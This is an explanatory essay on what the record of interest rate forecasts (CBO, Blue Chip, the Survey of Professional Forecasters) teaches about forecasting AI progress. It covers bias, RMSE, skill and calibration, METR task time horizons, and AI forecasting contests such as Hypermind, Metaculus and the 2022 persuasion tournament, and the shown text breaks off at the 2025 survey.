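# What the track record of interest rate forecasts teaches about forecasting AI

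## Interest rates, AI capabilities and how forecasts of them are scored

An interest rate is the price of borrowing money, usually stated as a percentage of the loan per year. Banks, governments and investors have forecast interest rates for decades, and because the rates are public, anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. People also forecast how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do on tests, or when they will reach some ability, but until the last few years there were few numbers to check these predictions against. The record of interest rate forecasts may hold lessons for forecasting AI, but how far they apply depends on how similar interest rates and AI capabilities are, and on what counts as a good forecast of either.

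### Two interest rates and who forecasts them

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate a central bank sets or steers. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans of the money they hold in accounts at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. As the St. Louis Fed explained in *How Does the Fed Use Its Monetary Policy Tools* (2022), the borrowing and lending banks determine the rate, and the Fed steers it into a target range. On 28 October 2026 the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 10 to 2 to keep that range at 3.75 to 4 percent, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

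The 10-year Treasury yield is roughly the annual return investors earn if they buy a 10-year US government note at today's price and hold it until the government repays. Trading among investors, not a committee, sets the yield, which falls when the note's price rises. Economists usually split it into the average policy rate that investors expect over the ten years and a term premium, which is extra return for the risk of tying up money for so long. Lenders use the yield to price mortgages and corporate debt, so 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026) treated a one-day rise of 0.13 percentage points in early December as news for borrowers.

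Anyone who borrows or lends over years has a reason to forecast these rates. Governments do too. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, needs interest rates mainly as an input to its 10-year budget projections, as CBO (2025) explained. Interest rate forecasts come from three places:

- **Surveys** collect numbers from professional forecasters and average them into a consensus forecast; the Blue Chip consensus, for example, averages about 50 private-sector forecasts, according to CBO (2023).
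- **Central bank projections** come from the people who will make the decision; in the Fed's "dot plot", as Bull (2019) described it in *Do You Dot Plot?*, up to 19 policymakers each mark where they think the policy rate should be at the end of the next few years.
- **Market prices** of futures, swaps and bonds contain a market-implied path, the future interest rates at which investors are trading today, though a term premium may be mixed in.

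The Fed itself follows both market-based and survey forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for the September meeting report that market prices implied a high probability of a quarter-point rise at that meeting, and that a survey showed a considerable chance of at least one such rise by the end of the year. The Fed did raise rates, for the first time since 2023 (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). In January, the CBO had expected the Fed to cut rates during 2026 (TTNews, *CBO Predicts Federal Reserve to Cut Rates in 2026*, 2026).

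### What people forecast about AI

The simplest target is a benchmark score, which is usually the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in 2025, included a path for scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can fix problems in real software. That summer Aaron Staley, replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best score was about 75 percent and had to reach 85 percent by the end of the month to match the scenario. A forum comment is a weak source, but this one shows how easy such a forecast is to check.

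Benchmark scores are hard to compare with each other, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a measure in units of human time. The task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

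p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time t, and b controls how quickly that chance drops as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly one half when t equals h, so h is the task time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone; models usually finish faster than people do. A horizon of about two hours also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

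METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated the horizon of the best models of the time at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was an obvious thing to forecast because a steady doubling can be extrapolated.

People also forecast when a milestone will be reached. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon work, writing for METR (2026), cited both kinds of forecast. Extending the long-run trend gives a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, in 2030. A more elaborate model from another group, AI Futures, estimates when the first "Automated Coder", roughly an AI that could replace a lab's programmers, will arrive. Changing one assumption in that model, about how fast the horizon's growth speeds up, moves the estimate from 2028 to 2050.

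### How to score a forecast

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast is made. It is unrelated to the task time horizon. Forecasts for next month are nearly always more accurate than forecasts for five years from now, so fair scoring compares forecasts with the same forecast horizon. CBO, for instance, scores its two-year and five-year forecasts separately.

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. That is the convention of CBO (2017), and under it a positive error is an overestimate. Two summaries of the errors do most of the work:

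- **Bias** is a tendency of errors to fall on one side over many forecasts. The usual measure is the plain average of the errors.
- **Root mean squared error (RMSE)** is the typical size of a miss. Square the errors, average them, take the square root. Squaring removes the signs, so misses in opposite directions cannot cancel, and it makes one big miss count for more than several small ones.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster predicts the policy rate one year ahead, four years in a row. The last column holds the errors of a no-change forecast, which predicts that the future value will equal today's.

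| Year | Rate today (%) | Forecast for next year (%) | Actual rate next year (%) | Forecaster's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The forecaster's errors add up to +2.0, so the bias is +0.5 percentage points, meaning the forecasts were half a point too high on average. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 0.25. Their average is 0.75, and the square root of that gives an RMSE of about 0.87 points. The miss in year 3 accounts for three quarters of the total squared error.

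The no-change forecast has a bias of about −0.13 and an RMSE of exactly 0.75. It beat the forecaster without using a model of the economy.

Skill is accuracy relative to a naive rule like this one. It is commonly measured as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's RMSE to the rule's. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the rule scores 0, and this forecaster scores about −0.15. Skill is the first measure to ask for, because an error of 0.87 points might be very good in a volatile decade and poor in a calm one.

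The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, which always equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (their spread around their own average). Here the average squared error of 0.75 is made up of 0.25 from bias and 0.50 from variance. If the forecaster had known to lower every forecast by half a point, the RMSE would have fallen to about 0.71, below that of the no-change rule. Nobody knows their bias in advance, and four forecasts are far too few to estimate it. Researchers still care whether errors lean one way, because a forecaster could, in principle, correct a consistent bias.

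Calibration applies to forecasts that come with probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and if ranges meant to contain the outcome two times in three do so. CBO (2026) gave roughly a two-thirds chance that the 10-year yield in 2026 would be between 3.5 and 4.8 percent. On 25 November it was 4.845 percent, slightly above the range. Even if the figure for the whole year falls outside the range, that would not show that CBO was badly calibrated, because about one such range in three should miss. Testing calibration takes many forecasts, so a milestone that happens once, like the first Automated Coder, can never test it by itself.

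### How the two series differ

Nobody disputes what past interest rates were. Every day, the New York Fed computes the federal funds rate as the size-weighted median rate on actual overnight loans, according to FRED's *Effective Federal Funds Rate (EFFR)*. Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026) gave the 10-year yield to a thousandth of a percentage point.

Rates also move in both directions. In the 52 weeks to that November day, the yield ranged from 3.961 percent in February to 5.310 percent in October. The policy rate has moved more. The Fed cut its target range to 0 to 0.25 percent in March 2020, according to the Chicago Fed's *The federal funds rate*. By July 2023 the range was 5.25 to 5.50 percent, the highest since early 2001, according to Kiplinger's *What Is the Federal Funds Rate?*. It has fallen considerably since.

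The task time horizon is a much less precise measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so forecasts of 2 hours and 20 hours would both be consistent with the measurement. The growth rate is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. A forecast of the pace of progress is therefore easier to score than a forecast of any one model's result, though audits of AI measurement have raised other doubts.

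The unit for AI time horizons is also less consistent than the one for interest rates. A percentage point of interest means the same thing at 2 percent as at 5, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises.

Scores out of 100 have a ceiling, and a test can no longer distinguish between models once they all reach it. The task time horizon has no formal maximum, but the supply of tasks used to measure it is limited. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks in METR's original calculation took people 8 hours or less, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it introduced new tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's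 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's post on its November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

Replacing an outdated test is sensible, but it makes earlier forecasts harder to score. Someone who forecast the horizon in 2025 had one set of tasks in mind, and the outcome may now be measured on another. Interest rate forecasts don't have quite this problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which looked for changes in the pace of progress, was also limited by a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

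Finally, AI measures mostly rise, so the no-change forecast is a weaker benchmark for them than for interest rates. In the worked example, that forecast had almost no bias because the rate ended near where it began. Each year's outcome is the next year's starting point, so the errors sum to the first rate minus the last. On a series that keeps rising, the same forecast is too low every time, so beating it shows very little skill. A fairer naive rule for AI is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue.

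It also makes sense to count errors in doublings rather than hours when the quantity being forecast keeps doubling. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 5 hours 43 minutes short, or about 1.8 doublings. The miss is probably best described as about eight months of progress, at that year's pace of one doubling every 135 days or so.

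### Naik's 2014 reviews

People were looking to other fields' forecasting records for lessons before any of these AI measures existed. In 2014 Vipul Naik, who was doing work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reviewed several such records, including those of political experts and technology forecasters. In a review of economic forecasts, *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, Naik wrote that the main aim was to learn how valuable forecasting is, rather than to study economic indicators.

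Naik listed the main regular surveys, the oldest dating from 1946, and a dozen papers that tested survey forecasts or modelled the incentives behind them. Studies from the 1970s and early 1980s had found the forecasts inaccurate and biased. From the 1990s on, researchers had larger and more frequent surveys to study, and mostly found little bias in the consensus, though some individual forecasters were biased. Naik concluded that consensus forecasts for countries like the United States "are not notably biased or inefficient", where efficient means roughly that they use the available information. When they missed, the cause was usually poor data or a shock to the economy.

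This finding covers growth, inflation and unemployment as well as interest rates, and later evidence on interest rates in particular points the other way. Unbiased forecasts can also be inaccurate. The no-change rule in the example above was nearly unbiased but still missed by a full point in two years out of four.

A reader of Naik's review also objected that excusing forecasts for missing shocks was like claiming to predict the weather except for typhoons and floods. Someone answered, correctly, that knowing whether to expect rain is still useful. But another commenter noted that shocks do a disproportionate share of the damage, so when the forecasts fail, they fail badly. The average error over thirty years can be small despite such failures, if a large miss upward in one decade offsets a large miss downward in another. RMSE squares each miss before averaging, so the misses can't cancel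 out.

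## Surveys of professional interest rate forecasters

Most of the scored record of US interest rate forecasts comes from two surveys of private economists and one government agency. The best-known survey, Blue Chip, consists of two monthly newsletters. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* supplies the consensus that CBO uses as a comparison. *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts* covers interest rates in detail. Its June 2018 issue (Wolters Kluwer, 2018), for example, gives the panel's average forecast for 15 interest rates, quarter by quarter, up to the third quarter of 2019. Twice a year the panel also forecasts rates for each year up to about six years ahead, plus an average for the five years after that.

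The Philadelphia Fed runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter and publishes each respondent's answers under a code number instead of a name.

CBO's forecasts come from its own economists rather than a survey. They have published one each winter since 1976, and since 1992 it has covered 11 years. The record is useful because CBO compares its accuracy with that of Blue Chip and the White House, though the three make different assumptions about policy. As CBO explained in its 2023 review, the law requires its economists to assume that current tax and spending laws will mostly stay in place. The White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget, and Blue Chip respondents make their own assumptions. At the start of 2021, many of those respondents probably expected more pandemic relief, which Congress passed in March, but CBO had to leave it out of its forecast.

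### Short-term rates, 1996 to 2015

In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) collected 20 years of forecasts of the 3-month Treasury bill rate, the yield on government debt that comes due in three months. The forecasts came from Blue Chip, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, CBO, the White House and the Fed's staff. The bill rate stays close to the policy rate, and the Fed staff's typical errors in forecasting the two rates were almost identical, so errors in these bill rate forecasts are a good guide to errors in policy rate forecasts.

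The table shows the RMSE, averaged across forecasters, in percentage points.

| Forecast made in | Current year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.91 | 2.02 | 2.41 | 2.80 |
| Second quarter | 0.72 | 1.95 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| Third quarter | 0.54 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.11 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.41 |

The nearer forecasts are for the average rate in the last quarter of the year, and many of the longer ones are for the average of the whole year. A first-quarter forecast for the current year therefore looks about three quarters ahead. The 0.11 in the bottom row shows little forecasting skill, because by then forecasters can see part of the quarter they are forecasting. The Fed staff usually finished in mid-December, when most of the quarter's rates were already known, and their RMSE was 0.06, against 0.17 for the Survey of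 Professional Forecasters.

Reifschneider and Tulip compared the typical miss of 2.80 points with the standard deviation of the bill rate over the same 20 years, which was 2.2 points. A standard deviation is calculated like an RMSE, with the series' average in place of the forecast, so someone who guessed the 1996–2015 average every year would have had an RMSE of 2.2. A forecaster with a larger RMSE would have done better to guess that average every year.

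Measured against the constant guess, first-quarter forecasts have a skill of about 0.59 for the current year, 0.08 for the next year, −0.10 two years ahead and −0.27 three years ahead. Reifschneider and Tulip therefore conclude that the longer forecasts have no predictive power, meaning that they explain little or none of the variation in what happened. The same was true of long forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment.

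The test is a bit harsh. Nobody in 1996 knew the average for the next 20 years, and anyone going by the previous 15 years would have guessed too high. RMSE also combines bias with other errors, so a forecaster who was exactly three points too high every year would fail the test despite having predicted every rise and fall. Still, professional forecasters had far more information than a single average, and their forecasts three years ahead were less accurate than that average.

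### Why a bigger panel doesn't help much

No forecaster was clearly more accurate than the rest. When Reifschneider and Tulip compared comparable forecasts, the RMSEs mostly differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point. In almost 90 percent of their comparisons, which also covered growth, unemployment and inflation, a statistical test could not rule out that all the forecasters were equally accurate.

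The usual remedy for unreliable forecasters is to average them, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. That only works if their errors differ. The errors of these forecasters typically had correlations between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the errors of n forecasters have no bias and are all the same typical size, and every pair has correlation r. Averaging the forecasts then multiplies the mean squared error by

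r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging five equally accurate forecasters with unrelated errors (r = 0) gives an RMSE 55 percent lower than a single forecaster's. The reduction is about 6 percent at r = 0.85 and less than 1 percent at r = 0.98. Adding more forecasters helps little when r is this high, because the mean squared error of the average can't fall below r times that of a single forecaster.

The Blue Chip and Survey of Professional Forecasters figures are averages of many people's forecasts. Individual forecasts vary more, but they often err in the same direction too. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the economists who gave six-month forecasts to the *Wall Street Journal* between 1982 and 2002. In about half of the surveys, most of the panel erred in the same direction on the Treasury bill rate, and this happened even more often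 for long-term Treasury bonds.

Reifschneider and Tulip don't find this surprising. All forecasters use the past as a guide, so when the economy reacts to a shock in an unusual way, they all miss. They also have mostly the same information. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right, and the same would apply to AI forecasters who all extrapolate the same chart.

### The 10-year yield during and after the long decline

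Interest rates trended downward from the early 1980s until the pandemic, and forecasters repeatedly overestimated them. CBO's 2023 review has the longest comparison. It scores forecasts of the average yield over two or five years, and a positive bias means the forecasts were too high. The sample starts in 1984, and its earliest forecasts are of a corporate bond rate, which forecasters predicted before they switched to the 10-year yield.

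| Forecaster | Bias, two-year | RMSE, two-year | Bias, five-year | RMSE, five-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | +0.4 | 0.8 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| White House | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| Blue Chip | +0.5 | 0.8 | +1.0 | 1.2 |

CBO's and Blue Chip's five-year forecasts were about one percentage point too high on average. This bias accounts for a bit over half of CBO's five-year mean squared error and about two thirds of Blue Chip's. The White House's forecasts had only about half as much bias but were slightly less accurate, because they had large misses in both directions that partly cancelled out in the average.

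Naik's review found little bias in consensus forecasts, and the forecast horizon explains part of the difference. CBO notes that studies applying more elaborate tests to its own and the White House's short-term forecasts have not found statistically significant bias. The bias is much larger five years ahead, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The five-year forecasts made between 1984 and 2018 overlap heavily and cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods, nearly all of them from one long decline in rates. CBO attributes the bias to forecasters underestimating the forces pulling rates down, such as an ageing population and more saving in emerging economies. There are more general models of why such errors persist, but the decline alone would make nearly any forecaster who expected rates to recover look biased.

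Accuracy also depended on the maturity of the debt and on Fed policy. In *Interest Rate Forecasts in Conventional and Unconventional Monetary Policy Periods*, a Cleveland Fed commentary, Oliver and Pasaogullari (2015) compared the accuracy of Blue Chip consensus forecasts for the federal funds rate and six Treasury yields in 1990–2008 and 2009–14. In the later period, the Fed held its policy rate near zero and bought bonds to push down long-term rates. Forecasts one quarter ahead were more accurate in that period at every maturity. Forecasts four quarters ahead were more accurate for short-term rates, about as accurate for the 5-year yield and slightly less accurate for the 10-year yield.

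Much of the improvement came from the Fed's commitment to keep its rate low for a long time, which made the rate easy to forecast. The 10-year yield also depends on the term premium and on guesses about when the Fed will change course. In one week of June 2013, after news that the Fed might slow its bond purchases, the 5-year and 10-year yields rose by about 0.4 percentage points. A low RMSE can therefore reflect a period that was easy to forecast rather than better forecasters.

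Forecasts were much worse at the end of the preceding period. In October 2008 the consensus was that the federal funds rate would average 2 percent that quarter, but it averaged 0.53 percent. Even the forecasts made in December were for 0.9 percent. To check whether the financial crisis was driving their comparison, Oliver and Pasaogullari left out 2008, and then both 2007 and 2008, and the results hardly changed.

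Ten years later, in June 2018, the panel expected all 15 interest rates in the survey to rise. The Blue Chip consensus forecast was that the federal funds rate would rise from 1.7 percent to 2.8 percent by the third quarter of 2019, and the 10-year yield from 3.0 to 3.5 percent. By the end of that quarter the federal funds rate was 2.04 percent, and three months later it was 1.55 percent, according to FRED's *Interest Rates and Price Indexes; Effective Federal Funds Rate (Percent), Level*. The 10-year yield had fallen below 2 percent.

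The most recent misses were too low rather than too high. In September 2025 CBO expected the 10-year yield to fall from an average of 4.3 percent that year to 3.9 percent in 2028, and a month earlier the White House budget office had forecast a fall to 3.5 percent. CRFB, a budget watchdog group, reports both forecasts in *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. In February 2026 CBO forecast an average of 4.1 percent for the year. On 25 September the yield reached 5.23 percent, the highest since 2007, according to Ma (2026), *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*. Ma attributed the rise to oil prices after the outbreak of war with Iran, a strong economy, government debt and heavy spending by AI companies. The yield was still above 5 percent in early December.

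Subtracting 0.9 points from each of CBO's five-year forecasts up to 2018 to correct the old bias would have cut the RMSE from 1.2 to about 0.8. The same correction would lower CBO's February 2026 forecast of the 2026–2030 average from about 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent. Nobody will know the actual average until 2030, but so far the correction would have made the forecast worse. CBO's latest review, from July 2025, adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison, but it also came out before the 2026 rise.

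### The June 2018 consensus

The long-range forecast in the same June 2018 issue of Blue Chip shows how much the scoring method matters. The panel's consensus was that the federal funds rate would average 3.0 percent in each year from 2020 through 2024. The actual yearly averages below are from Macrotrends' *Federal Funds Rate*. For 2022 and 2023, they match the Fed's monthly series, as republished in Equibles' *Federal Funds Effective Rate*, to within 0.01 points.

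| Year | Consensus, June 2018 (%) | Actual average (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.0 | 0.36 | +2.64 |
| 2021 | 3.0 | 0.08 | +2.92 |
| 2022 | 3.0 | 1.68 | +1.32 |
| 2023 | 3.0 | 5.03 | −2.03 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 5.15 | −2.15 |
| Five-year average | 3.0 | 2.46 | +0.54 |

The consensus missed by at least 1.3 points every year, and its RMSE was 2.28. Over the five years it was only about half a point too high on average, which is respectable for a forecast made that far ahead. The average was small because two large misses mostly cancelled, as the pandemic pushed the rate to almost zero and inflation then pushed it above 5 percent.

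A flat forecast like this one can't have an RMSE below the standard deviation of the outcomes, which was 2.21 points here. It is the same every year, so all the variation in outcomes becomes error, and any bias adds to that error.

CBO's method compares five-year averages, so it would count this whole episode as an error of 0.54 points. The five-year RMSEs in CBO's comparison are therefore not comparable with those of Reifschneider and Tulip, who scored each forecast for a single quarter or year. Which score is fairer depends on what the forecast is for. A government that pays interest every year may care mostly about the average. A company that planned in 2018 to borrow at a short-term rate in 2023 would have paid about two points more than it expected. In AI forecasts, errors in opposite directions will cancel out less often, because measures like the task time horizon mostly rise.

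The amount of disagreement within the panel didn't indicate how large the errors would be either. Blue Chip publishes the averages of the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts. For each year from 2020 to 2024, the highest averaged 3.5 or 3.6 percent and the lowest averaged 2.4 to 2.6 percent. The actual rate was outside that range in all five years. These averages only measure how much the panel disagreed, and Wolters Kluwer never presented them as a range that should contain the outcome. It told readers in the newsletter to apply the long-range numbers "cautiously", because few forces can be judged accurately over such long periods.

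Seven years later the panel made a similar forecast. The June issue of Wolters Kluwer's *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts* (2025) puts the federal funds rate at 3.4 percent in 2026 and at 3.1 or 3.2 percent in every year after that to 2031. The 10-year yield is 4.0 or 4.1 percent throughout. The following January, CBO (2026) similarly expected the federal funds rate to be 3.4 percent at the end of 2026 and to stay there through 2028.

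The economists behind this flat line may still expect large moves in rates. If they don't know the direction or timing, the middle of the range is a sensible forecast for each year. The panel's growing agreement is harder to defend. In the 2018 survey, the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts of the federal funds rate was between 0.9 and 1.2 points. In 2025 it was 0.5 or 0.6 points, although the rate had fallen to zero and risen above 5 percent in the meantime.

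### What forecasters gain by standing out or fitting in

Besides trying to be accurate, forecasters have employers and clients to impress, which could affect the forecasts they give in surveys. Mitchell and Pearce review two opposing ideas about how this might happen.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that forecasters have reasons to herd, meaning that they keep their forecasts close to the consensus. An economist who is wrong alone looks incompetent, but can blame the economy if everyone else was wrong too. Laster and colleagues (1999) and Lamont (2002) suggested that forecasters can instead benefit from publishing forecasts more extreme than what they believe, because being right when everyone else is wrong brings publicity and clients.

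The evidence that forecasters try to stand out comes mostly from which ones do. Lamont used *Business Week*'s annual survey of forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Economists who owned their own firms, and so had the most to gain from publicity, made more radical forecasts than the others. Forecasters also moved further from the average forecast as they got older. Laster and colleagues found a similar pattern by industry in Blue Chip's growth forecasts, although they knew only what kind of employer each forecaster had.

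Mitchell and Pearce tested both results on interest rates and on the dollar-yen exchange rate. The *Wall Street Journal* panel suits these tests because the newspaper prints each economist's name and employer next to the forecast. Statisticians also revise past growth figures but never past interest rates, so it is clear what the economists were trying to predict. The panel grew from 12 economists in January 1982 to 55 in July 2002, most of them at banks and securities firms. Independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than those at financial institutions, as the publicity theory implies, but Mitchell and Pearce did not find the effect of age.

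This is at best suggestive evidence of strategic exaggeration. An independent economist might also make unusual forecasts because they hold unusual beliefs or have no colleague to talk them out of it. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether an economist is exaggerating or honestly disagrees.

It is also hard to pick out better forecasters from the panel. In Mitchell and Pearce's study, most of the economists were less accurate than a no-change forecast. Seven of the 33 who had answered at least 20 surveys had a statistically significant bias in their Treasury bill rate forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce also cite a more encouraging study by Cho (1996), in which about 80 percent of 24 forecasters beat the no-change rule on the short-term rate between 1989 and 1994, though very few did on the long-term rate.

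Incentives are also a poor explanation for two decades of forecasts that were too high. Forecasters who seek publicity can stand out by going above or below the consensus, so averaging their forecasts would cancel much of the exaggeration. Herding keeps forecasters near the consensus but does not determine where the consensus is. It might make the panel slower to correct a wrong consensus, since nobody wants to be the first to leave it.

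Herding would also mean that 50 respondents provide far fewer than 50 independent opinions. It may explain the narrow spread in the 2025 Blue Chip survey, though the economists may simply have agreed. Comparing economists' named forecasts with their anonymous ones would help distinguish the two explanations, because anonymous forecasters have less reason to stay close to the consensus.

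## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress

The Congressional Budget Office can score almost fifty years of its forecasts. Nearly all the scored forecasts of AI progress date from 2019 or later and come from a few contests and surveys, most of which ran only once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". That is true of forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which nobody can score yet. But well over a hundred narrower questions, many of them about benchmark scores, have resolved, meaning their answers are known.

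### The first contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high school mathematics competition problems. The best model at the time solved about 7 percent of them, and the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. At the end of that month Google published results for its language model Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025.

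Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence intervals. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a larger set of 111 questions from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions into one forecast. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

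Metaculus forecasts are probability distributions, so Open Philanthropy tested for bias by checking how much probability each forecast had put below the value that occurred. If forecasts are unbiased, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They did so across all 69 questions, but not within the categories. The forecasts were too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and paper counts, and perhaps slightly too high on economic indicators. These errors cancelled in the total, much as the Blue Chip panel's errors did between 2020 and 2024.

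The overestimates are weak evidence about AI itself. Some of the computing questions covered the power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in a six-month window depends on when conferences fall. The underestimates are harder to dismiss, because benchmark scores at least measure what AI systems can do.

The forecasts were also not very precise. Metaculus uses a base-2 logarithmic score, under which a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers scores zero. The average on these questions was 0.70, against 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. That means the forecasters gave the true values about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, compared with about 4.5 times on the site as a whole. On about three questions in ten, they did worse than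 the even spread. Questions with more forecasters didn't score higher, though each had 25 to 100, and beyond that number extra people may have added little.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

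Four of the results are about AI. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
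| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Even good forecasters sometimes see things happen that they thought unlikely. But if these four outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Each outcome depended on how quickly large language models improved, so the four misses are probably best counted as one mistake about that pace, which most of the participants shared.

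In contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So forecasters don't always underestimate technological progress.

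The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may just have been more enthusiastic about their own field. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That would put the public sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

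Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

This looks like the record on interest rates, where professional forecasts for three years ahead were less accurate than a constant guess, but the reasons differ. The simple algorithms did well partly because many of the tournament's questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The no-change forecast's good score can't have come from the AI questions, because in all four the old value was soon far out of date.

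Accuracy on these questions did little to show whom to trust about the distant future, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero.

### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to analyse the answers.

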